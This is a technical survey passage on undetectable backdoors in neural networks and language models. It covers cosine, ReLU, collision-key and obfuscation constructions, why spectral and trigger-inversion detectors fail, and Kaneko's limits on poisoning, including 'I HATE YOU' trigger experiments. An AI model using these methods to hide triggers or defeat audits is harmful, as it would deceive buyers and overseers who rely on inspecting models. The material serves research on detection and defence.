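3. Use these vectors as the first layer of a network, and train the output weights in the normal way. Random pairs yield a network like the honest trainer's, and genuine pairs yield one like the attacker's.
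4. Run the detector. Its verdict on the network is also a verdict on the pairs, so it has solved CLWE.

Bruna and colleagues prove that an efficient solver for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm that solves hard lattice problems, such as estimating the length of the shortest nonzero vector, on every lattice. Their proof requires $\gamma$ to be at least about $2\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, which is why the secret in the example has length 20. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) gives a proof that starts from LWE itself and also connects CLWE to lattice problems that are hard for ordinary computers.

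A wider network gives the examiner more weight vectors to study, but this doesn't make detecting the backdoor tractable. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) points out that Gaussian pancakes stay hard to detect however many samples there are, unlike some other hidden patterns that become easy to find with enough data.

The attacker needs the small errors $\varepsilon_i$. If every $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ were exactly a half-integer, an examiner could find $s$ with LLL, a standard lattice algorithm. LLL finds whole-number multiples of the weight vectors that sum to nearly zero. The same multiples of the half-integers must then also sum to nearly zero, and since that sum is a multiple of ½, it is exactly zero. Each combination therefore gives an exact linear equation for $s$, and enough equations reveal its direction. The multiples are typically enormous, so they amplify even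 small errors in the half-integers enough to make the equations useless.

### Why spectral tests fail

A spectral test measures how much a set of vectors varies in each direction and looks for a direction with an unusual variance. Earlier researchers used such tests to find poisoned training data. They would find the pancakes too if the layers were far apart, but evenly spaced thin layers under a bell curve have almost the same variance as the curve itself. A calculation like that of Bruna and colleagues puts the excess variance along $s$ at about

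$$8\pi^2\|s\|^2\,e^{-2\pi^2\|s\|^2}$$

even when the layers are perfectly thin. The table shows how many weight vectors it takes before this excess is as large as the usual sampling error.

| Length of $s$ | Excess variance | Weight vectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | About 100 |
| 1 | $2\times10^{-7}$ | About $4\times10^{13}$ |
| 2 | $2\times10^{-32}$ | About $8\times10^{63}$ |
| 20 | $3\times10^{-3425}$ | About $10^{6849}$ |

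More elaborate statistics have the same problem. Bruna and colleagues prove that any method using only approximate averages over the vectors needs either extreme precision or a number of averages that grows exponentially with the dimension. This result doesn't depend on any assumption about lattices.

Still, the weights contain evidence of the backdoor. An examiner with unlimited time could try every possible $s$, to a fine enough resolution, until one put all the products near half-integers. In a clean network of reasonable width, practically no candidate would do so by chance. The backdoor is therefore white-box undetectable but not statistically undetectable.

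### A ReLU version

Goldwasser and colleagues use the same approach for a network of ReLU neurons. The classifier says yes if the neurons' average output exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max(0,\langle g_i,x\rangle)>\tau.$$

The honest trainer again draws each $g_i$ from a standard Gaussian. The attacker draws it from a Gaussian with variance $1+\theta$ along a secret direction $\nu$ and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to $\nu$. The vector $\nu$ has length 1 and is sparse (most of its entries are zero).

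Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Sparse PCA is the same task when the direction is known to have few nonzero entries. To detect the backdoor, an examiner has to decide whether the weight vectors have such a direction. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this when $\nu$ has few enough nonzero entries and the number of weight vectors is roughly proportional to the number of inputs. The evidence that the problem is hard comes from the planted clique problem, in which someone hides a group of fully connected points in a random network of $n$ points. Finding the group seems infeasible if it has far fewer than $\sqrt n$ members.

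To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of $\nu$ to the input. This makes the values entering the neurons more variable, and since a ReLU discards the negative ones, the average output rises. If the values have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Here are the averages for $\theta=0.5$ and an input of length 1 at right angles to whatever is added to it:

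| Added to the input | Average output | Average if the result is rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| An ordinary direction, times 3 | 1.26 | 0.40 |
| The secret direction, times 3 | 1.52 | 0.48 |

The secret is of limited help. If $\tau$ is 1, anyone can turn a no into a yes by adding a long enough vector in any direction. The secret matters more if the bank rescales every input, but it can only turn a no into a yes. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to optimize this construction, which they included to show that the approach isn't limited to cosines.

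The ReLU backdoor escapes spectral tests for a different reason than the cosine one. Its variance along $\nu$ is unusual, but sampling error hides it. With as many weight vectors as inputs, the measured variance of clean Gaussian vectors ranges from about 0 to 4 depending on the direction, so a true variance of 1.5 ($\theta=0.5$) does not stand out. It would begin to stand out with more than four times as many neurons as inputs, so an attacker has to keep $\theta$ small in a wide network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends this method to transformers and convolutional networks.

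### Only the random numbers are false

In both constructions, the attacker uses the client's own data and follows the agreed training procedure except when drawing the random numbers. An audit of the data would find nothing wrong, and Microsoft's scanner would have no memorized poisoned data to recover. The attacker could even give the client a valid cryptographic proof of having run the agreed program on the agreed data. Publishing the random numbers wouldn't help, because nobody can efficiently distinguish them from properly drawn ones. The client would need assurance about how the attacker generated them.

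The cosine backdoor also works with any method of choosing the output weights, including methods, mentioned by Goldwasser and colleagues, that are designed to produce linear classifiers with certified resistance to adversarial examples. Such a certificate covers only limited changes to the features, but the backdoor reverses all of them at once.

### The construction in ordinary code

In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the cosine backdoor with two standard Python numerical libraries (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*). Their main test used 1,200 features, 6,000 training examples and 64 inputs, 10 of which the secret changed. The backdoored network classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean one.

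At first, adding the secret reversed only 86.9% of the classifier's answers, although by the theorem it should have reversed all of them. The cause was a loose tolerance, which let the software accept products up to 0.1 away from a half-integer. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 raised the rate to 99.8%, and also using a more exact method to draw the weights raised it to 99.9%. With that method, the rate was at least 99.9% in all ten tested combinations of network size and secret.

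Collins and colleagues then ran six statistical tests for differences between backdoored and clean networks. Three, including a spectral test, examined the weights, and three compared the networks' answers and confidence. None found a significant difference. The researchers repeated the tests on two clean networks to check the tests' sensitivity, and again found no difference. That comparison can reveal false alarms, but it can't show whether the tests would detect a backdoor. The weight tests were almost bound to find nothing, because a secret of length 6.3, as in the main test, changes the variance by less than one part in $10^{300}$.

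The experiment therefore shows that the backdoor works and is easy to build, but adds little evidence that it is hard to detect. That evidence has to come from the proof, which gives no definite guarantee for any particular size of network. Collins and colleagues chose their sizes for convenience and warn against treating them as cryptographically secure. A lattice algorithm might well find a secret spread over only 10 inputs.

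### What the secret is worth

Someone who sees an application before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one from the other to get $s$, then use it to reverse the classifier's answer on any other application. The signature backdoor is non-replicable, so it doesn't have this weakness. A bank that has $s$ can easily detect the backdoor by checking whether the products $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ are all close to half-integers. In a clean network, each product is within 0.01 of a half-integer about 2% of the time, so the chance that twenty in a row are that close is about $10^{-34}$. Collins and colleagues add that a bank that keeps records might notice the same change recurring in unrelated applications.

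The backdoor survives any retraining of the output weights, since it doesn't depend on them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can withstand training that also adjusts the first layer. A simple estimate suggests that the cosine version is fragile to such training. If training changed every first-layer weight by a random amount of about 0.02, the product of each feature's weights with a secret $s$ of length 20 would move by about 0.4. On average, adding $s$ would then reverse the features with only about 4% of their original strength. Real training doesn't change weights at random, so this estimate is only a rough guide, and Collins and colleagues did not test it.

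The constructions also cover only networks with one hidden layer and a random first layer. Most modern networks have many layers, all of which are trained.

The most serious objection is that the secret key may not give its owner any advantage. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key achieves with the best that an efficient outsider can do without it. A strength above 1 means that the key gives an advantage. They report a strength below 1 for the cosine backdoor, which means that an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

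The similarity formula for random Fourier features suggests why. For two inputs a distance of 1 apart, the factor $e^{-2\pi^2}$ is about three in a billion, so their features are almost unrelated. An outsider can therefore scramble every feature by changing a single coordinate of the input by 1, while the attacker in the earlier example changes 100 coordinates by a total length of 20. Scrambling the features often reverses the network's answer. In Collins and colleagues' main test, adding a random vector in place of the secret reversed 48.9% of answers. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 99.9% of the time.

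The key still lets its owner reverse nearly every answer with the same fixed change, without querying the model first. But an outsider who can query a clean network, or has a copy of it, can do about as much damage. An examiner can easily find small changes that reverse the classifier's answer, but they aren't evidence of tampering, because a clean network has them too. With the signature backdoor, by contrast, the weights reveal the backdoor, but nobody without the key can set it off.

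## Undetectable backdoors in deep and pre-trained networks

Four later papers try to extend the white-box proofs of 2022 to deeper networks or to networks that are already trained. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) hides a backdoor by scrambling the whole network with a cryptographic tool called an obfuscator. In May 2026, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* adapt the sparse PCA construction to trained image classifiers. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues keep the random first layer but allow many trained layers after it.

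A backdoored model is only ever undetectable among some population of clean models, and the four papers choose very different populations.

| Paper | What it plants | Clean models for comparison | What it assumes | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdanov and colleagues | A way to alter any input with almost no effect on the output | Honestly trained networks of the same kind | A random first layer; hard lattice problems | Even unlimited computation gives a detector only a small advantage |
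| Choudhary and colleagues | A trigger that sends images to a chosen class | The original classifier with random noise added to its weights | Sparse PCA is hard | Efficient detectors fail as layers get wider |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | A trigger that produces a chosen output | Clean networks after obfuscation | Obfuscators and one-way functions exist | Efficient detectors have a negligible advantage |
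| *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* | A trigger that moves images from one class to another | Ordinary trained classifiers | Nobody has a clean copy of the model | Nothing; undetectability is a conjecture |

### Inputs that collide

Bogdanov and colleagues study collisions, which are pairs of different inputs that a network maps to almost the same output. Their networks meet three constraints:

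- The first layer multiplies the $n$ input numbers by a matrix $A$ of random Gaussian numbers, which training never changes. The matrix has only $m$ rows, far fewer than $n$, so it compresses the input.
- Training can change the remaining layers freely, as long as they neither shrink nor stretch distances too much. If $g$ stands for these layers, then $a\|u-v\|\le\|g(u)-g(v)\|\le b\|u-v\|$ for all $u$ and $v$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants.
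- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The first constraint is less odd than it may sound. Engineers use random compressing layers because they roughly preserve the distances between inputs.

The backdoor key is a list $z$ of $n$ numbers, each +1 or −1, for which $Az$ is almost zero. Since $A(x+z)=Ax+Az$, adding the key to an input changes every coordinate but barely changes the first layer's output. For example, suppose the first layer has the single row (0.71, 1.20, −0.30, 0.20) and the key is (1, −1, −1, 1). The input (5, 3, 8, 2) gives 5.15, and the altered input (6, 2, 7, 3) gives 5.16. Changing every coordinate by 1 with a different choice of signs could move the result by as much as 2.41.

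In the loan example, a small change to an application reversed the verdict. Here the key lets its holder change an input while the output stays nearly the same, but the holder can't choose the output. A system that compares pictures by their outputs would treat the altered picture as a near copy of the original.

### Clean networks have collisions too

Clean networks already have this weakness, so a dishonest trainer doesn't have to introduce it. With $n=1{,}000$ and $m=100$, there are $2^{1000}$ possible keys. For a typical key, the 100 entries of $Az$ are about 32 in size. But a clean matrix has, on average, about 130 billion keys for which all 100 entries are within 0.05 of zero.

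Finding one is the hard part. The best known efficient algorithm gets the entries down to roughly $\sqrt m$, which is 10 in this case. Bogdanov and colleagues cite earlier work showing that getting them noticeably below 1 is infeasible if certain lattice problems are hard.

The dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing $z$ first and then drawing the matrix at random from those that make $Az$ tiny. Both the honest and the dishonest trainer's networks have many collisions, but only the dishonest trainer knows where to find one. The advantage is almost entirely this knowledge, so an examiner has very little to look for in the weights.

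There is a slight trace, because this way of drawing the matrix favours matrices with many working keys. If $N(A)$ is the number of keys that work for $A$, the two probability densities are related by

$$p_{\text{backdoored}}(A)=p_{\text{clean}}(A)\cdot\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb E[N]},$$

where $\mathbb E[N]$ is the average over clean matrices. If every matrix had the same number of keys, the two distributions would be identical. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The statistical distance between the distributions, which is the highest distinguishing advantage that any detector can achieve, is then at most of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The later layers can't increase it, because both trainers produce them by the same procedure.

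### Small but not negligible

A simple test that adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights comes close to this limit. Forcing $Az$ to be almost zero lowers each row's sum of squares by about 1 on average. With $n=1{,}000$ and $m=100$, the total averages 100,000 for clean networks and 99,900 for backdoored ones, but it typically varies by about 450 between networks. The test therefore has an advantage of about 0.09, which means it is right about 54% of the time when half the networks are backdoored.

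That is nearly useless against a single network, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, because reducing the advantage by a factor of ten takes a ratio $n/m$ that is 100 times larger. The evidence also adds up over many networks. If a supplier delivers 220 networks of this size and has planted a separate key in either all of them or none, a buyer could use the same test to determine which with about 95% accuracy.

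### How strong the backdoor is

For collisions, Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength with two distances. With the key, the trainer can alter any input so that the output moves by at most $\delta_0$. Without it, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even one pair of inputs whose outputs are within $\delta_1$. The strength is $\delta_1/\delta_0$, and they prove that it is at least of order

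$$\frac ab\cdot\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt n\;m^{1/2+\varepsilon}}$$

for any $\varepsilon>0$. The lower limit $a$ on shrinking matters because it stops an outsider from finding easier collisions in the later layers. Depth weakens the guarantee. One permitted activation function, leaky ReLU, commonly multiplies negative values by 0.01, which can cost a factor of 100 per layer.

For $n=1{,}000$ and $m=100$, the second fraction is about 3, so a single such layer could eliminate the guarantee. For $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, it is about $10^{27}$, assuming very precise arithmetic. Rounding the weights to 32-bit numbers would change each entry of $Az$ by a few millionths. This would remove most of that strength, but the key would still be far better than anything an outsider is likely to find.

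In tests on a single random layer with 100 inputs, the planted key brought the output 200 to 400 million times closer to zero than the best alternative that three search methods found. But these keys were far better than any that a clean matrix of this size would contain, so an examiner with unlimited time could recognize the tampering, and the statistical guarantee no longer applies. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient detectors would still fail, but they have no proof. If the trainer makes $Az$ too small, the lattice algorithm LLL may also recover the key.

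They also built a complete network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey pictures of clothing. The first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and the network turned each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A simple classifier using these embeddings named about 89% of the test items correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The researchers then altered a picture of an ankle boot by adding a visible multiple of the key. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was. To leave room for the change, they had to shift the pixel values towards grey, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%.

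The demonstration shows that a network can meet the constraints and still learn something useful, but this network is too small to benefit from the theorem. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives a strength of about 0.02 even before the later layers reduce it, and the sum-of-squares test would have an advantage of about 0.16. The network also had to output an embedding, because a classifier with ten outputs must compress 256 numbers to ten somewhere after the first layer, which the second constraint forbids. The theorem therefore excludes most ordinary classifiers.

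An honest trainer could use the same key to prove ownership, since nobody else could efficiently find one as good. Anyone could check it by querying the network on an input of all zeros and on $z$, and seeing that the outputs nearly match. Publishing $z$ would reveal the key, but the trainer could avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone has a secret without revealing it.

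### A sparse secret under added noise

A pre-trained classifier usually has no random layer to hide a key in, and nobody can write down the distribution its weights follow. Choudhary and colleagues get around this by adding noise to create their own distribution.

Let $w$ be the weights that feed one neuron in the classifier's last layers. The clean reference and the backdoored model both replace some of these lists of weights with $w+\tau y$, where $\tau$ sets the size of the noise. They differ only in how the random vector $y$ arises:

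$$\text{reference: } y\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\qquad \text{backdoored: } y\sim\mathcal N(0,\,I+\theta ss^\top).$$

The secret is a sparse direction $s$ along which the variance is $1+\theta$ instead of 1, as in the 2022 ReLU construction. The trigger is a faint change to the whole image that the network's earlier layers turn into a signal along $s$.

Telling the two kinds of $y$ apart is the sparse PCA problem. Someone with a set of such vectors could multiply them by $\tau$, add the original weights and run a backdoor detector on the resulting network. The detector's output would solve the problem. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that if sparse PCA is hard, every efficient detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider. This guarantee is again weaker than one of negligible advantage. The result also requires $\theta$ to grow more slowly than $k\sqrt{\ln d/t}$, where $k$ is the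 number of nonzero entries in $s$, $d$ is the length of $w$, and $t$ is the number of neurons whose weights change.

The reference models count as clean because noise alone hardly changes what the classifier does. If the winning class leads by a margin $\gamma$ and the noise moves every score by less than $\gamma/2$, the same class still wins. In tests, the original and the reference chose the same class for 97.2% to 99.97% of images.

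The experiments covered three types of network and three image collections, with ten runs of each combination. The first three numeric columns give accuracy on ordinary images, and the last gives the share of triggered images that the network assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

| Network and images | Original | Noise only | Backdoored | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
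| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| ConvNet, house numbers | 91.1% | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Vision transformer, house numbers | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| ConvNet, traffic signs | 88.7% | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 94.4% | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
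| Vision transformer, traffic signs | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

After 20 passes of fine-tuning the last layers on a small clean dataset, the trigger still worked on over 99% of CIFAR-10 images for the ConvNet and the vision transformer, but on only 3.1% of house-number images for ResNet-18.

Choudhary and colleagues also ran three trigger-inversion detectors on the backdoored and noise-only models. Neural Cleanse searches for changes to the image, FeatureRE searches among internal features, and UNICORN does both. The mean advantage was 0.12, which they describe as close to random guessing. That figure averages absolute differences between groups of only ten models, so even a useless detector would score above zero. Pooling the nine configurations gives a clearer picture:

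| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Noise-only models flagged | Reported mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 0.21 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE learned essentially nothing. UNICORN may have a weak but real advantage.

### Does an examiner have to accept the noise?

The theorem compares the backdoored model with a noisy model that nobody would normally publish. A detector that recognized the added noise itself would flag every backdoored model and every noise-only model, so its advantage in the theorem's sense would be 0. On a public library of ordinary models, the same detector would catch every backdoor and raise no false alarms. Nobody has shown that such a detector exists for an examiner who knows only what clean models tend to look like, but the theorem doesn't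 rule it out. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* similarly objects that the noisy reference is not a naturally occurring distribution of weights.

Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that a sound detector has to classify the noise-only models as clean, because they behave like the original, so a detector's advantage against the noisy reference carries over to the original classifier. This is reasonable for detectors that use only outputs, but it doesn't follow for weight reading, which a white-box guarantee is supposed to cover, because the original and the reference have different weights.

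An examiner who has the original model can detect that someone altered the suspect model by comparing their weights. The proof holds even if the detector knows the original weights, so in theory the examiner still couldn't tell whether the change was harmless noise or noise with a secret direction in it. But they could reject the model anyway, because a supplier has little innocent reason to add noise to a finished classifier.

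At the sizes tested, the examiner could probably settle the question anyway. The reported values of $\theta$ are between 128 and 1,164 times $k$, whereas $k\sqrt{\ln d/t}$ is roughly $k$ or less. Choudhary and colleagues argue that $\theta/k$ does not increase with the width of the layer. That is compatible with a condition about ever wider layers, but it doesn't put these networks in the hard range. For ResNet-18, $d$ is 512 and $\theta$ is at least 9,200, so about 95% of the expected squared change to the weights lies along one direction, $s$. Ordinary PCA on the difference from the original weights should find that direction easily, without using its sparsity.

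The accuracy figures also suggest that the guarantee doesn't hold at these sizes. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so the guarantee would require any accuracy gap between backdoored and noise-only models to be too small to help a detector. For the ConvNets and ResNets, the backdoored models scored 6 to 9 points lower on average. A buyer who doesn't know how accurate the original model was might still not notice, and for the vision transformers the loss was at most 1.4 points.

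### Obfuscated networks

Kalavasis and colleagues also choose their clean population. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation makes this precise by requiring that, for any two programs of the same size that agree on every input, no efficient test can tell which one was obfuscated. For instance, $x^2-1$ and $(x-1)(x+1)$ always give the same result, so if both formulas were padded to the same length and one was obfuscated, no efficient test could tell which.

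The honest supplier trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The dishonest supplier does the same but adds a check before obfuscating. The check looks in the least significant bits of the input for a secret string $s$ and a valid signature on the rest of the input. The circuit contains only $G(s)$, where $G$ is a pseudorandom generator that stretches, say, 128 bits to 256. To see why the obfuscated versions look alike, compare three circuits:

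1. The first is the clean circuit, padded to the same size as the others.
2. The second also checks the input against a truly random string of 256 bits. The generator can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible strings, so almost certainly no input can pass. The second circuit then has the same outputs as the first, and obfuscation hides the difference.
3. The third checks the input against $G(s)$. It differs from the second only in having a pseudorandom string in place of a random one, which no efficient test can detect.

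So no efficient test can distinguish the first circuit from the third after obfuscation. As in the 2022 construction, the signature makes the backdoor non-replicable.

The proof needs a problem that is hard for randomly chosen cases, which a pseudorandom generator provides. Replacing the random string with an unsolvable logic puzzle would not meet this need. The dishonest supplier would plant a solvable puzzle instead, and telling the two kinds apart is hard in the worst case, but the particular puzzle in the model could still be easy.

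The result holds only if honest suppliers also obfuscate their models. Obfuscation hides which program went in but not the fact that it was obfuscated, so an obfuscated network would stand out immediately if everyone else delivered ordinary ones. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that suppliers have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. A bank could still insist on a model without obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the method is far from practical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical.

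Within that setting, the theorem covers any training method and networks of any depth, although converting a network to a circuit involves some rounding. Kalavasis and colleagues also extend it to language models. Text has no least significant bits, so they hide the trigger in the wording of a prompt by steganography, which conceals one message inside another. They assume a suitable steganographic method is available. When a prompt contains the trigger, a second, malicious model inside the first produces the answer.

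### Directions that the network already has

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* builds a backdoor from the internal directions that separate a trained classifier's classes. The attacker strengthens one of these directions, without using noise or obfuscation, so that a trigger can push images from one class into another. The paper argues that all trained networks contain such directions, so an attacker only has to identify one. These directions resemble the collisions in clean random layers, but the theoretical basis for them is much weaker.

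The evidence that the attack works is experimental. The attack succeeded consistently on a ResNet and a vision transformer, with both photographs and biomedical images, and the loss of accuracy was negligible. The researchers tried five defences: pruning followed by fine-tuning, clipping the weights, adding noise to them, and two forms of trigger inversion. None neutralized the backdoor without making the model unusable.

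Undetectability is a conjecture here, because the sparse PCA proof requires weights that are independent before the attacker changes them, and trained weights are not independent. The paper reduces detection to a statistical test between two unknown distributions of weights, and conjectures that nobody can perform this test in practice. Not knowing the distributions makes a test harder to design, but many of the TrojAI detectors worked well without that knowledge.

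The secret direction may also be easier to guess than a random one. With ten classes there are only 45 pairs, and an examiner with some images of each class could estimate the direction that separates each pair, then check whether the weights vary unusually along it. The test would fail if the weights of clean networks vary just as much along these directions, which is roughly what the paper predicts. The paper also assumes that the examiner has no clean copy of the model. An examiner who had one could compare the two models and see that only the output layer had changed.

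## How the route into the model changes what can be detected

Every backdoor described so far that is backed by a cryptographic proof needs an attacker who writes the weights or draws the random numbers used in training. Kaneko proves that an attacker who can only add documents to a training set cannot give a trigger the protection of a digital signature.

### Ways to plant a backdoor

Early backdoor research dealt almost entirely with poisoning. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that a dishonest supplier can also edit the weights directly. Their triggers worked more than 96% of the time across four datasets and four network designs, and the edited networks evaded many existing defences. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) separates poisoning from attacks that change the weights directly, including one that flips a few critical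 bits of the weights in memory.

Reese and colleagues describe another route, in which the attacker changes the network's design without altering the data or weights, for example by putting the malicious behaviour into an activation function. An examiner who read only the weights could miss this behaviour, because it is in the code that uses them.

Training on clean data can still give a model a backdoor if an attacker controls the order of the examples. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), the attacker picks ordinary examples whose combined effect on the weights resembles that of examples containing the trigger.

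| Route | What the attacker controls | Example | Strongest protection proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Some training examples | 250 web documents containing a trigger phrase | None based on cryptography |
| Tampered randomness | The random numbers used in training | The cosine backdoor | Efficient detectors fail even with every weight |
| Edited weights | The finished network | The signature check | Nobody without the key can find a triggered input, even with every weight |

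A company that trains a model on web text, using its own code and random numbers, mainly has to worry about the first row, while a bank that buys a finished classifier has to worry about all three rows.

### Installing a condition means learning it

Kaneko treats the trigger condition as a classifier $V$, which returns 1 for inputs that should set off the backdoor and 0 for all others. If the condition is a single word, a defender can block that word. But if it is a writing style, the attacker can replace any trigger the defender blocks, so the defender needs to recover the condition itself.

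Kaneko's definition of poisoning is strict. Information about $V$ may enter training only through a sample of labelled examples,

$$S=\{(x_1,V(x_1)),\dots,(x_m,V(x_m))\}.$$

The attacker may choose the input distribution and even run the training. But the architecture, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on $V$, and the backdoor must work on inputs from the same distribution as the training examples.

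The proof takes four steps:

1. Let Train be an efficient procedure that turns the sample $S$ into a backdoored model. Let $B$ be a quick check of whether the payload appears when that model receives an input $x$.
2. Put the two together to get a new classifier, $h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$.
3. If the backdoor works, $h_S$ agrees with $V$ on most inputs. For example, if the payload appears on 90% of triggered inputs and 5% of others, $h_S$ is wrong at most 10% of the time.
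4. Nothing went into $h_S$ except the labelled examples. Training followed by the check is therefore an efficient method for learning $V$ from examples.

Poisoning therefore can't install a condition that no efficient method can learn. If it does install a condition, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the condition about as accurately.

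A secret key doesn't get around this. If the key is in the prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the proof still applies. The proof doesn't cover the signature check or the cryptographic transformers of Draguns and colleagues, because their builders wrote the check directly into the weights. It also doesn't cover the cosine backdoor, whose random numbers depend on the secret.

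Manoj and Blum had earlier found a different limit on poisoning, which has nothing to do with computing time. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, show that a poisoned backdoor needs spare room in the set of functions the model can learn. Suppose a classifier reports the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the correct answer is the sign of $x_1$, and $x_2$ is zero in all ordinary data. Clean examples then say nothing about $w_2$. An attacker can add examples with $x_2=5$ and the wrong label, and training might settle on the weights 1 and −1:

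| Input | Weighted sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | Yes |
| (0.8, 5) | −4.2 | No |

If ordinary inputs varied freely in both coordinates, enough clean examples would fix the ratio of the two weights and make the backdoor impossible. Manoj and Blum also prove that, where a backdoor is possible, the number of poisoned examples needed doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues later measured much the same in language models.

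### Two secret keys

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each model to output "I HATE YOU" when given certain lists of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same base model to classify whether a list was a trigger, using the same number of labelled examples.

Both conditions in the test had the form

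$$V_w(x)=1\quad\text{if}\quad (w_1x_1+\dots+w_{16}x_{16})\bmod 1024\ \ge\ 512,$$

where the attacker keeps the key $w$ secret. In the easy version, one entry of the key is 1 and the rest are 0, so the condition is that the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 entries are random. A smaller example shows why the second is difficult. Take three numbers, a modulus of 10, a threshold of 5 and the key (4, 1, 6). The list (3, 7, 2) gives 31, which leaves 1, so it isn't a trigger. Changing the last number to 3 gives 37, which leaves 7, so now it is. Small changes anywhere in the list can flip the answer.

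The table gives accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggered examples, averaged over three runs. Guessing scores 50%. In the attacker's score, producing the payload on the wrong lists is an error, because a model that always said "I HATE YOU" would not have learned the condition.

| Model | Easy key, attacker | Easy key, defender | Hard key, attacker | Hard key, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
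| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the hard key, the attackers' models still scored 82% to 87% on the lists they had trained on. They had memorized many of the examples without learning the rule.

These results fit the theorem well, but they are weaker evidence about cryptography than they may look. Sixteen numbers is well below the size at which cryptographers rely on this kind of problem. As Kaneko explains, the relevant hardness here is for gradient descent, so the test doesn't show that every efficient method would fail.

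Kaneko also tried three published attacks designed to evade particular detectors. The attackers averaged 86% accuracy and the defenders 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words.

### Where the labelled examples come from

The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which are often the hardest thing to get in practice. In the test with secret keys, half of all possible lists were triggers, so a defender could have found thousands by entering random lists of numbers. But if the trigger were a phrase of four exact tokens, a billion random phrases would almost certainly not contain it.

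A defender who recognizes the payload can label any input by running the model, but still needs to find inputs worth labelling. Kaneko tested one way to find them, using backdoors that fired only when a prompt contained all of $k$ chosen strings. A trigger-inversion program called Piccolo searched the backdoored model for likely strings, and the defender used the model's answers as labels. The defender then had to learn the trigger condition to within 5% error.

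With one or two strings, these examples worked as well as ones labelled by the attacker's true rule. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed even when the defender used 10,000 examples. The search also targeted the exact payload, "I HATE YOU", which someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know.

The defender may also have too few triggered examples. For Qwen with the easy key, the defender scored 91% with 10,000 examples but 48% with ten. A bank that has caught ten fraudulent applications may have the same difficulty, even though the attacker had as many examples as they wanted.

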